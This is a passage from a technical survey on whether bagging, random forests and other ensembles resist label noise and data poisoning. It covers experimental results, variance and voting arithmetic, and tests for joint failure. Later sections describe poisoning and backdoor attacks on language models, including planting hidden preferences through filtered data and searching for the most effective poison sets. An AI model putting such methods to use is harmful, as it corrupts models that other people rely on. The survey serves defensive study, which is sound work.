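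With wrong labels in both sets, full bagging had the best score in 273 of the 340 runs, partial bagging in 42 and the single machine in 25. Full bagging did especially well on handwritten digits, which were used in ten of the 17 tasks. If each data set counts equally, full bagging won 65% of the time. With no wrong labels and the same weighting, the single machine won most often, at 37%.

### Why it helped to resample the positives

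Comparing partial and full bagging shows what happens when every ensemble member gets the same few bad examples. For the digit 7, the training set had 50 positives and a pile of 2,000 other examples. When all 50 positives were correct and the pile contained 200 hidden sevens, partial bagging scored 84.0–88.0 and full bagging 90.0–91.4. When five of the 50 positives were also wrong, partial bagging fell by about 12 points and full bagging by less than two.

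In partial bagging, every member trains on all five wrong positives, with a high penalty for classifying them as negative, so the errors bias all 50 members in the same direction. Full bagging trains different members on different subsets of the five. Resampling may not account for the whole difference, though, because Claesen and colleagues also tuned the penalty on positives in full bagging, whereas partial bagging sets it by a formula.

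They explain the result partly with Grandvalet's argument about influence. A support vector machine gives each training example a weight between zero and a cap. An example well inside its own class gets zero, and one on the wrong side of the boundary gets the cap. If the learned boundary is roughly right, a mislabelled example is on the wrong side for its label, so it gets the cap. Bagging leaves that example out of some members' training sets, which reduces its average weight.

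Their other explanation is that the share of wrong labels varies between samples, especially small ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 12% of random samples of 20 examples contain no wrong labels, while about 13% contain four or more. Ensemble members trained on different samples then make different mistakes, which voting can partly cancel.

Three features of Claesen and colleagues' experiments may make bagging look better than it would elsewhere. They chose the share of wrong labels for each data set by looking for levels at which the methods differed visibly. They tuned four settings for full bagging and two for the single machine. On the digits, the single machine could draw only a straight boundary, whereas a vote among several straight boundaries can produce a bent one. For the digit 8, full bagging was already more than 20 points ahead with no wrong labels. The digit 7 is a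 fairer example because the two methods started within about a point of each other.

### Smaller samples and wrong labels

Sub-bagging also reduces the influence of wrong labels when hardly any member is clean. Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2014), in *Improving the Robustness of Bagging with Reduced Sampling Size*, flipped up to 20% of the training labels at random and trained ensembles of 500 decision trees. They left the test labels alone and averaged over 100 divisions of the data. They compared sample sizes with one another, without a single tree as a baseline, so their results measure what smaller samples add to ordinary bagging. The error rates were as follows:

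| Data | Draws per member, as a share of the training set | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threenorm (artificial) | 100% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| Threenorm (artificial) | 20% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 19.0% | 21.6% |
| Pima (diabetes records) | 100% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 26.0% | 29.2% |
| Pima (diabetes records) | 20% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 24.8% | 25.5% |

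Small samples gave lower error in every column, but they substantially reduced the effect of wrong labels only on the diabetes records. There, a 20% rate of wrong labels raised the error of ordinary bagging by 4.6 points and that of the small-sample ensemble by 1.7. On Threenorm, the small-sample ensemble was more accurate to begin with, but wrong labels raised both methods' error by nearly the same amount, 3.9 points for ordinary bagging and 3.8 for the small-sample ensemble.

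Sabzevari and colleagues explain the protection by considering an isolated mislabelled example, one whose neighbours mostly have the correct label. They grew each tree until it fitted its own sample perfectly, so trees whose samples include the mislabelled example give the wrong answer close to it, while the rest follow its neighbours and give the right answer. With full-size bootstrap replicates, 63% of the samples contain any given example, so the wrong answer wins the vote. With samples a fifth of that size, only 18% contain it, so the right answer wins.

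When the number of draws was above about 69% of the training set, the Threenorm ensembles reproduced every training label, including the false ones. This changes below 69% because each example then reaches fewer than half of the trees, so most trees never train on a given poisoned example.

With 20% of the Threenorm training labels wrong at random, the ensemble lost 3.8 points. Each training set had 300 examples, so 60 labels were wrong, and each member trained on a small sample of 60 draws. The chance that a member received no wrong label was about 1 in 650,000, so clean members cannot explain the result. The ensemble coped because most members were right in most places, although nearly all had some bad data. The certificate for random samples could cover at most three altered examples in this set-up, even with a unanimous vote.

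A larger study, *Small margin ensembles can be robust to class-label noise* (Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez, 2015), covered 25 data sets. With no wrong labels, ensembles trained on samples 20% the size of the training set significantly beat those trained on full-size samples on 15 data sets and lost on seven. With 20% of the labels wrong, they won on 21 and lost on three. The change was larger for 10% samples, which went from nine wins and 11 losses to 20 wins and three losses. Very small samples can therefore be a poor choice on clean data even though they work well on mislabeled data, which makes it hard to choose a sample size without knowing whether the labels are clean.

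Even the best ensemble lost a good deal of accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong. Its average error was 1.42, on a scale where ordinary bagging with no wrong labels has an average error of 1.00.

### Random forests and boosting

The same study tested random forests, which train each tree on a bootstrap replicate and choose a new random set of features at every split. This differs from Ho's method but still shows how random feature choice performs with bad training data. On clean data, random forests were the most accurate ensembles, with an average error of 0.94 on the scale above. With 20% wrong labels, bagging with samples of 20% or 40% had the lowest average error.

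Smaller samples helped random forests less than they helped bagging. With no wrong labels, forests trained on 20% samples were more accurate than those trained on full-size samples on one data set and less accurate on 21. With 20% of labels wrong, they were more accurate on 11 and less accurate on nine. Sabzevari and colleagues think this is because random feature choice already makes the trees differ, so smaller samples add little useful variety and make each tree less accurate.

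Some ensembles, such as boosting, do not tolerate wrong labels. Boosting trains its members one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier members got wrong, so the influence of mislabelled examples tends to grow. On Threenorm, boosting had the worst accuracy of the ensembles in the study once 20% of the labels were wrong.

Sabzevari and colleagues also cite a 1996 finding by Ali and Pazzani that an ensemble's advantage over a single learner is generally smaller when labels are wrong. The support vector results show the opposite on several tasks, so the advantage varies with the base learner and the type of ensemble.

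### Random errors are easier than an attack

Sabzevari and colleagues flipped labels uniformly at random to avoid assuming any pattern in the errors. They distinguish this from errors that are more common in one class or concentrated in certain regions of the data, such as the boundary between classes. An attacker would probably prefer regional errors, because a wrong label near the boundary has fewer correctly labelled neighbours to counteract it. Sabzevari and colleagues warn that small samples help little there.

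Flipping several neighbouring labels would also defeat the mechanism. Suppose each member draws a fifth as many examples as the training set holds, and a member errs in a region if it receives at least one of c flipped examples there. The share of members that err is about

1 − e^(−0.2c).

The share of models trained on at least one flipped example is 18% for one flip, 45% for three and 55% for four. Four flips close together could therefore decide the vote in that region, while four scattered over the data might have no effect. This is the worst case, since real learners may need more than one bad example before they err.

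### Poisoned botnet detectors

Apruzzese and colleagues tested poison designed to do harm. They used more than 20 million records of network connections, some from machines infected with one of seven families of botnet malware, which lets an attacker control the machines remotely. They trained separate detectors for each family, using random forests, neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers. In every training and test set, 85% of the records were legitimate.

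In their scenario, an attacker wants to spread a new variant of the malware. The attacker can write to the server that stores the training data and knows that the detector periodically retrains on those data. The attacker cannot interact with the detector and does not know whether it is an ensemble.

To simulate the new variant, Apruzzese and colleagues slightly altered malicious records, adding 1 to 5 seconds to the duration, 1 to 1,024 bytes to the amount of data and 1 to 10 to the number of packets. They labelled the altered records as benign and injected some into each training set.

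Before the poisoning, all three types of detector recognised the new variant about as often as other methods recognise unfamiliar malware. After retraining on the poisoned data, their performance dropped significantly. The random forests were not immune, even though they used both bootstrap replicates and random features. The test did not include an individual decision tree, so it cannot show whether poisoning harms a forest less than it would harm one tree.

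The vote's failure here is not surprising, because the false records lay close together, in the same region as the malware the attacker planned to use later. Such records are much harder to outvote than an isolated random error. With enough of them, most trees would be trained on several, and the wrong label might even be more common than the right one in that region.

The study also includes evasion tests, in which detection rates fell to about a third of their original level, but that figure does not measure protection against poisoning.

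The defence they propose against poisoning disguises the stored training data rather than using an ensemble. The owner might double every duration and divide every byte count by ten before storing the data, then reverse this before retraining. If an attacker unaware of the disguise writes a record with a duration of 2 and 240 bytes straight into the database, the detector trains on a duration of 1 and 2,400 bytes. The defence significantly reduced the damage in their tests, but it would not stop a spammer whose messages arrive through the normal route, because the owner would disguise and restore them correctly like any others.

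### Deciding which member gets which example

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) applies hash-based partitions to random forests, so each member of the ensemble is a whole random forest. The untargeted attacks are meant to lower accuracy in general instead of protecting one kind of input. Some flip the labels of randomly chosen examples, so those results are closer to the label noise experiments than to the botnet attack. The relevant baseline is a single random forest, which is already an ensemble of trees.

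Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question whether the owner should spread the poison evenly across the ensemble's members, as random sampling and hashing both tend to do. Suppose an ensemble has 20 members and an attacker flips 100 labels. An even spread gives each member about five. If five false labels are enough to ruin a member, the owner would do better to concentrate all 100 in a few members and keep the rest clean. If a member can tolerate ten, the even spread is better.

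The method gives each training example a risk score based on several indicators of poisoning, then uses the scores to divide the examples among the ensemble members. Like weighted bagging, it keeps every example, so a legitimate example with a high score still helps train one member.

Bena and colleagues assume an attacker who flips labels to make a classifier miss one class, such as malware. The attacker can see the whole data set but doesn't know which model the owner uses and doesn't adapt the attack to the defence. They justify this assumption by arguing that most real cyberattacks are unsophisticated. They report that their method was more robust than existing ensemble techniques, even with a moderate number of members, provided the training set was robust enough to begin with.

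That result may not hold against an attacker who knows the indicators and can choose flips that look safe. Unlike a hash, a risk score depends on the rest of the training set as well as on the example itself, so one false label could change other examples' scores and move them to different members. The usual vote-counting guarantee would then no longer apply.

### The measurements side by side

The clearest measured gain against a deliberate attack still comes from the experiment on language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Cretu and colleagues went further in one respect by changing their attack to defeat the ensemble.

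Lower figures are better throughout the table. For Claesen and colleagues' experiments, the figures show how far the precision–recall score fell short of perfect. In Cretu and colleagues' rows, the ensemble cleaned the training data for a single final detector. A blank cell means the figure is missing, not zero.

| Study | Data | Attack or error | Poison fraction | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
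| Cretu and colleagues | Network traffic, Anagram detector | Attack packets already in the traffic | | 100% missed | 0% missed |
| Cretu and colleagues | Network traffic, Anagram detector | Attack packet added to every time slice | | | 62–71% missed |
| Shieh and Kamm | Breast cancer records | Random contamination | 25% | 44% wrongly rejected | 16% wrongly rejected |
| Biggio and colleagues (2011) | Spam filter and web intrusion detector | Deliberate poisoning | | | |
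| Claesen and colleagues | Breast cancer records | Random label flips | 30% | 19.8–37.5 points | 2.4–3.8 points |
| Claesen and colleagues | Handwritten digit 7 | Random label flips | 10% | 38.4–41.3 points | 9.8–12.1 points |
| Claesen and colleagues | IJCNN 2001 competition data | Random label flips | 10% | 26.6–30.2 points | 24.8–28.0 points |
| Sabzevari and colleagues (2014) | Diabetes records | Random label flips | 20% | | 29.2% error with full-size samples, 25.5% with small ones |
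| Sabzevari and colleagues (2015) | 25 data sets | Random label flips | 20% | | 1.42 times the error of ordinary bagging on clean data |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Botnet traffic | Malicious records labelled benign | | | |
| *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* | Several data sets | Untargeted poisoning, including random label flips | | | |
| Bena and colleagues | Tabular data with two classes | Label flips against one class | | | |
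| *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* | Language model preference data | Deliberate alterations | 10% | Up to 47% of attacks succeeded | Under 3% succeeded |

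## When does shared training data make the members fail together?

Averaging and voting reduce errors that differ between members but do little to reduce errors that members share. Bagged members share much of their training data. A full-size bootstrap replicate contains about 63% of the original examples, so any two replicates have about 40% of the original examples in common (0.63 × 0.63). Random subspace members share every example and label.

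### Why adding members does not remove a shared error

Suppose a member's output has variance s² across possible training sets, and the outputs of any two members have correlation c. The correlation is 0 if the outputs vary independently and 1 if they always move together. The average of M members then has variance

cs² + (1 − c)s²/M.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. If c = 0.4 and s² = 1, the variance is 0.412 with 50 members and 0.401 with 500, and no number of members brings it below 0.4.

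A low correlation doesn't guarantee a gain either. For example, a filter that estimates how often a word occurs in spam by counting all the training mail has some variance v in its estimate. A full-size replicate adds sampling noise of about the same size, so each member has variance 2v. Two members share only the v that comes from the original training set, so c is 0.5 and the floor cs² is v. If each member instead draws a tenth as many emails, c falls to 1/11 but s² rises to 11v, and the floor is still v. In both cases averaging removes only the noise that resampling added.

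Poison also shifts all the members in the same direction, and this formula omits that shift because variance measures only scatter. If poison adds 0.5 to every member's spam score for a legitimate message that would have scored 0.2, the average is 0.7 whether the ensemble has five members or 5,000.

Voting has the same weakness. Suppose 51 members are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about 0.14% of the time. Now suppose that half the time all 51 share one outcome, which is wrong 30% of the time, and otherwise they err independently. The majority is then wrong about

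0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0.14% ≈ 15%

of the time. That is roughly a hundred times worse, although no individual member has become less accurate. The correlation between two members' errors is now 0.5, and extra members can remove only the 0.07 percentage points that come from the independent half.

A vote can be wrong more often than one of its members. Suppose poison makes each member wrong on 55% of one kind of message and 5% of the rest, both kinds are equally common, and the members' errors are otherwise independent. Each member is then wrong 30% of the time overall. A vote of 51 members is wrong on about 76% of the first kind and almost none of the second, or 38% overall. With 501 members, the overall error rate rises to 49%. Voting amplifies whichever answer most members tend to give, so an attacker only has to push each member's error rate on the chosen messages above one half.

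### Many similar poisoned examples

Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, give the example of a dishonest company that sends out spam containing a competitor's name until the filter starts blocking the competitor's mail. Each of these emails links the name to spam, so it hardly matters which of them a member receives. If there are 100, practically every full-size replicate contains dozens, and all the members learn to treat the name as a sign of spam.

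Removing near-duplicates before training would reduce this shared exposure, but would also remove some legitimate bulk mail. Using small samples or disjoint partitions would reduce it too, but would leave each member with less data to learn from.

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* adds a step after hashing, in which each forest's training set takes an even share of examples from every hash partition. This keeps the training sets disjoint and equal in size, but identical poisoned examples, which hashing alone would put in a single partition, can end up spread across all the forests.

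Smaller samples may not help if a member responds to the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one language model to adore a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving concise answers to ordinary requests. They filtered out every answer that visibly favoured the target and trained other models on the rest, which looked like harmless examples of brevity. The trained models still picked up the preference. In a test on one model, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

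Draganov and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Souly and colleagues, who found that the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether an attack succeeded. A member trained on a tenth of the data gets about a tenth of the poisoned examples, which may be too few for the attack to work if the absolute number matters. But the poisoned share of its data stays about the same, so if the share matters, the smaller sample doesn't protect it unless the sample happens to be clean. With 40% of the data poisoned, even a sample of 30 examples is clean only about once in 4.5 million draws.

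### A base learner that barely reacts to resampling

Resampling barely changes SpamBayes's word scores under the dictionary attack, so the ensemble's members will nearly always agree about a message. Their 51 votes therefore carry little more information than one.

A less stable base learner, such as a deep decision tree, would make the members differ more, but it may also make each of them easier to poison. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) compared strongly and weakly regularised versions of the same algorithms and found that poisoning harmed the weakly regularised versions more.

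The higher variance of an unstable learner can cancel most of the benefit of its lower correlation. A stable learner with c = 0.9 and s² = 1 has a floor of 0.9, and an unstable one with c = 0.4 and s² = 2 has a floor of 0.8. The floor falls by only about a tenth, even though the correlation falls by more than half. The unstable learner may also shift further under attack, and averaging does not reduce that shift.

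Giving members different random features also makes them differ, but it helps little when the poison uses most of the vocabulary. Alternatively, the owner could combine different algorithms, but would then have to tune and maintain several filters, some less accurate than the best one. This protects only if the same poison does not harm them all.

### Steps that run once on the whole training set

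Preprocessing the data before dividing it lets poisoned examples affect members that never receive them. A vocabulary, a scaling factor or a set of sampling weights computed from all the mail depends on the attacker's mail too. Shared preprocessing also undermines the vote-counting certificates, because their proofs assume that a poisoned example affects only the members that train on it.

Feature selection is the best-studied case. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) reports attacks on three methods for choosing which features a malware detector should use. The detector counted 114 keywords in PDF files. Each training set had 300 files, and the attacker added up to 75 more, so up to 20% of the total was poisoned. An optimisation procedure chose the keyword counts in the poisoned files to do the most damage.

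Xiao and colleagues used a stability index to compare the features selected with and without the attack. If two lists of k features, out of d in total, have m features in common, the index is

(md − k²) / [k(d − k)].

Identical lists score 1, and lists chosen at random score 0 on average. With 114 keywords and lists of 30, a score of 0 means about eight keywords in common. LASSO, a method that gives most features a weight of exactly zero, made nearly random choices with less than 5% poison, or about 15 files added to the 300. At 20% poison, its classification error rose from 2% to 20%. Copying random files and flipping their labels did far less damage, another sign that tests on random errors overstate how well a defence works.

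Ridge regression, which keeps more features than LASSO, resisted poisoning somewhat better. LASSO is considered robust because keeping few features makes a model less sensitive to random noise, but Xiao and colleagues describe poison as a "systematic bias" rather than random noise. They suggest that ridge regression's more even weights reduce the effect of each training example. This is close to the argument for random feature subsets, applied here to actual poisoning.

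None of these experiments used an ensemble. But if an owner picks 20,000 words from poisoned mail and trains 51 members on them, every member works with the attacker's choice of words. Random subspaces don't help, because they draw from the same list. Each member could instead select features from its own sample, but this multiplies the work by 51 and only helps if the samples are small enough for many to contain little or no poison. A member with only 50 emails can hardly judge which of 20,000 words are informative. A fixed word list from a trusted outside source avoids both problems, although it will lack the new words that spammers invent.

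Scaling is easier to protect. If the owner divides each keyword count by the largest count in the training set, one planted file with 2,000 copies of a keyword would squeeze ordinary counts of 0 to 20 into the range 0 to 0.01 for every member. Xiao and colleagues capped all counts at 20 and divided by 20, so no planted file could change the scale. They note that without a cap, an attacker could influence training arbitrarily. A cap discards differences between counts above it, but theirs did not affect accuracy on unpoisoned data.

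Shared labelling is harder to fix. If one antivirus program labels all the files and an attacker knows a kind of malware that it misses, the attacker can get the same kind of wrong label into every partition, even though no two partitions share a file. Using a different labeller for each member would make these mistakes less alike, but several competent labellers cost more than one and may miss the same malware.

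Weighted bagging can also make the members fail together, because it computes its outlier weights once for all of them. If a dense cluster of poison gets high weights, every member draws too much of it. Each member could compute its own weights from a small random subset of the data, but density estimates from fewer examples are less reliable, and a large cluster would still look dense in most subsets.

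### Poison made for one model often harms others

An ensemble of different algorithms would be a strong defence if poison worked only on the model it was designed for. Demontis and colleagues tested whether it also works on other models. In their scenario, the attacker has neither the target model nor its training data, so they train a surrogate model on similar data, optimise poison against it, and plant the poison in the target's training set.

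One test used classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 500 training images and up to 125 poisoned ones. Poison made for linear classifiers and support vector machines often harmed other types of model as well. Occasionally it did more damage than poison optimised against the target itself, probably because good attacks were easier to find on a smoother surrogate (the model used to make the poison). The best surrogates were usually regularised about as strongly as the target. Tests on photographs of faces gave broadly the same results.

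Much of the variation comes down to the gradients of the two models. Here a gradient is the direction in which a small change to a poisoned example raises the trained model's error fastest. If ĝ is the surrogate's gradient and g the target's, their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (ĝ · g) / (|ĝ| |g|).

For small changes, R is also the damage that poison aimed at the surrogate does to the target, as a fraction of the most damage possible. If R is 1, the attacker loses nothing by using the surrogate, and if R is 0, the poison has no effect on the target.

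Bagged members use the same algorithm and settings, and any two share 40% of the original examples. They should be better aligned with one another than a support vector machine is with a neural network, so poison that can transfer between algorithms should transfer easily between bagged members.

In one result that favours ensembles, Demontis and colleagues found random forests of 100 trees "quite robust" to the poison, which they called surprising. They suggest that forests are flexible enough to fit odd examples without changing their predictions elsewhere. But the poison was optimised against other types of model, because the optimisation method cannot attack trees directly. Demontis and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack designed for forests. They also did not test a single tree on its own, so the robustness may come from the trees rather than from combining them. Apruzzese and colleagues'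 botnet detectors included forests that failed when the poison lay close to the malware it was meant to protect.

The same poisoned data can affect several language models even when they come from different developers, which makes them about as varied as an ensemble's members could be. Draganov and colleagues trained three other models on data generated by Gemma 3 and measured how often each named the target as its favourite, which none of them ever did without poisoning.

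| Model | Target: Ronald Reagan | Target: Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

The models differ widely, and voting could reduce failures for Catholicism. If the three failed independently, a majority would name Catholicism about 21% of the time, compared with 30% for the average member. For Reagan, the majority would fail about 73% of the time, more than the average member's 59%. Training different models on the same data therefore does not guarantee a clean majority.

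*PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 language models from several families and found none immune. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced the attacker's behaviour in 38.8% of cases on average, and 11 of the models exceeded 70% in their worst configuration. Because the average is below one half, majority voting could still help, provided the models fail on different inputs.

Poison optimised against an undefended model can also harm a defended one. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) optimised poison against an ordinary regression model without using knowledge of the defence. They balanced damage against the risk of detection, which favours many slightly altered examples over a few extreme ones. The attack got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended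 one. Such poison also departs from Biggio and colleagues' 2011 assumption that poisoned examples are outliers.

Proda, a defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe, uses bootstrap samples without a vote. It trains a model on each of many small groups of examples, finds the training examples that each model fits best, retrains on those and keeps the model with the lowest error. This works if a model trained on a clean group fits the clean data clearly better than any poisoned model fits the examples selected for it. When there are many poisoned examples and they look ordinary, the model with the lowest error may also fit the poison.

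### An attacker who knows about the ensemble

An attacker who expects an ensemble doesn't have to rely on poison carrying over from one classifier to another. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to optimise a poisoned example against one classifier. The method copies an honest example, flips its label and then changes its features in small steps. After each step it retrains the classifier and calculates which direction of change would most increase the error on separate data. It stops when a further step barely increases that error.

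Against an ensemble, the attacker can apply the same method to the members' average error:

A(P) = [L₁(P) + L₂(P) + … + L_M(P)] / M.

Let P be the batch of poison, Lⱼ(P) the error of member j after training on a random sample of the attacker's data and P, and A(P) the average of these errors. Changes to P that raise A(P) harm the members in general, because harm to one member and help to another cancel out in the average. Averaging the members' predictions cannot remove this shared damage.

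The alignment R gives an idea of how much this helps the attacker. Suppose all the members' gradients have the same length and any two have an alignment of 0.5. Poison aimed at a single member then does half of the possible damage to each of the others. The average of M gradients has an alignment with each member of

√([1 + (M − 1)R] / M),

which is 0.71 for 51 members. Aiming at the average therefore does about 71% of the possible damage to every member at once. This is a calculation for small changes, and it assumes that every member receives the poison.

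The attacker doesn't need gradients if training runs take little compute. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied language-model backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the input contains a certain trigger. They kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied only which examples they poisoned. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

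The search method SAILS trains a small model on results from actual training runs to predict how well a set of poisoned examples will work. It then ranks huge numbers of candidate sets and tests a shortlist. In full-scale training, its choices succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 28% for random sets. Most of the search used smaller training runs, at a cost of roughly $75 to $150 per task.

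Muhamed and colleagues attacked single models, but their search needs only a measured success rate, which an attacker could also get from a simulated ensemble. Training 51 members instead of one model in each run would raise the cost to between $3,800 and $7,700 if nothing else changed, which would deter a casual spammer but not a well-funded attacker.

### Does it help to keep the random draws secret?

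A defender can argue that the attacker does not know which examples each member will receive, particularly if the defender draws new random samples at every retraining. This idea has some experimental support, though from a test of evasion rather than poisoning. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), Biggio, Fumera and Roli drew 100 bootstrap samples of 1,000 emails and used each to compute a different set of weights for SpamAssassin's tests. The defender picked one set at random. Spammers then altered their test messages to get through the filter, but did not alter the training emails.

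With no attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam. It missed 19.55% when the spammers knew which set of weights the owner had picked, and 11.21% when they knew all 100 sets but not which one was in use. Keeping the choice secret therefore prevented about 45% of the extra missed spam, even though the spammers knew the exact odds. They did worse because they sometimes altered a message too little to get it through, or gave up on one that could have succeeded.

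This benefit probably doesn't carry over to poisoning a large ensemble. The owner in the 2008 experiment used one random classifier, whose weights could be far from typical. A bagged ensemble combines many random draws, so its behaviour is much more predictable than any single member's, and adding members leaves the owner with less to hide. With 51 members, a given poisoned example reaches 63% of them, give or take about 7 percentage points. With 5,001 members, the margin is 0.7 points.

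An attacker can also simulate the draws. In the calculation above, poison aimed at the average of 51 simulated members does 71% of the possible damage to each of them, and 70% to a new member from a fresh draw. Keeping the actual samples secret therefore reduces the damage by about one percentage point, if the attacker's data resemble the owner's.

An attacker may not find it difficult to get data similar to the training set. Xiao and colleagues ran their attack on feature selection with the real training set and again with 300 other files from the same source, and saw no substantial difference in the damage. Keeping the draws secret hinders an attacker less than keeping the training data secret, because it hides only how the owner divides the data.

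Hiding the data itself can make a great difference. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that for some feature selection problems, LASSO is very likely to be safe from an attacker who cannot see the training set, yet highly vulnerable to one who can. In these problems, a training set usually has one "unstable" feature that a few poisoned examples can push into the selection, but an attacker has to inspect the data to find it. The PDF experiment suggests that real problems can differ from these, perhaps because the same keywords are vulnerable in any sample of PDF files.

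Fresh draws are still worth making, since they take almost no extra work and keep attackers from targeting examples that happen to land in unusually many members' training samples. But Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, advise designers to assume as little as possible about what they can keep secret. By that standard, a test of bagging should let the attacker know the base learner, the sample size and the number of members, and keep at most the random draws secret.

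### How to measure joint failure

An ensemble's overall accuracy does not reveal whether its members fail together. A more useful test compares the members' errors with and without a suspect batch, such as all the mail from one group of senders or from one week:

1. Train the ensemble on all the data, and record which members are wrong on each of a set of trusted test messages.
2. Remove the suspect batch, repeat every preparation step and train the ensemble again.
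3. Count the wrong members for each test message in both versions.
4. Repeat the comparison with randomly chosen batches of the same size, to see how much the counts change by chance.

If the batch is harmless, removing it should make no more difference than removing a random one. If it causes joint failure, a large majority of members will get some messages wrong when trained with the batch, but only a few will without it. Joint failure also changes how the number of wrong members varies across messages. If 51 members each err 30% of the time independently, most messages will have between 9 and 22 wrong members, but if the errors occur together, many messages will have almost none or almost all members wrong.

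The same counts give an estimate of the correlation. Let p be the average error rate, and V the variance, from message to message, of the share of members that are wrong. Then

c = [V / (p(1 − p)) − 1/M] / (1 − 1/M).

In the earlier example where the members share one outcome half the time, V is about 0.107 and c is 0.5. Some correlation is normal even on clean data, because some messages are hard for every member. The warning sign is a clear rise in c or p when the batch is present.

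Repeating the preparation steps matters because a vocabulary or scaling factor left over from the poisoned data would harm both versions equally, so comparing them would not reveal the harm. The owner can also compare the two vocabularies with the stability index that Xiao and colleagues used.

Bagging reduces the computation needed to test a single suspect email, because about 37% of the members were trained without it and can serve as the comparison group. This doesn't work for a batch of 100 emails, because practically every full-size bootstrap replicate contains at least one of them.

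Testing emails one at a time can also mislead because, as Muhamed and colleagues point out, poisoned examples interact. Some are redundant, so removing one changes nothing while another remains, and some have a strong effect only in combination. They also tried TRAK, which estimates each example's separate influence on a model. On one of their three tasks, in the smaller training runs, the set with the highest TRAK scores had a 0% success rate, while random sets averaged 28%. A defender who ranked suspect examples by such scores could easily clear the most harmful ones. Testing batches avoids this, but with 51 members and 20 candidate batches it requires more than a thousand extra training runs, not counting those for the random comparisons.

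The test messages also have to include the kind the attacker is targeting. In *PoisonForge*, the planted behaviour appeared in only 0.47% of responses to unrelated tasks, so an owner who tested the models only on such tasks would have seen almost nothing wrong. Comparing the members' outputs may not reveal the attack either, because members that have all learned the same error agree with one another.
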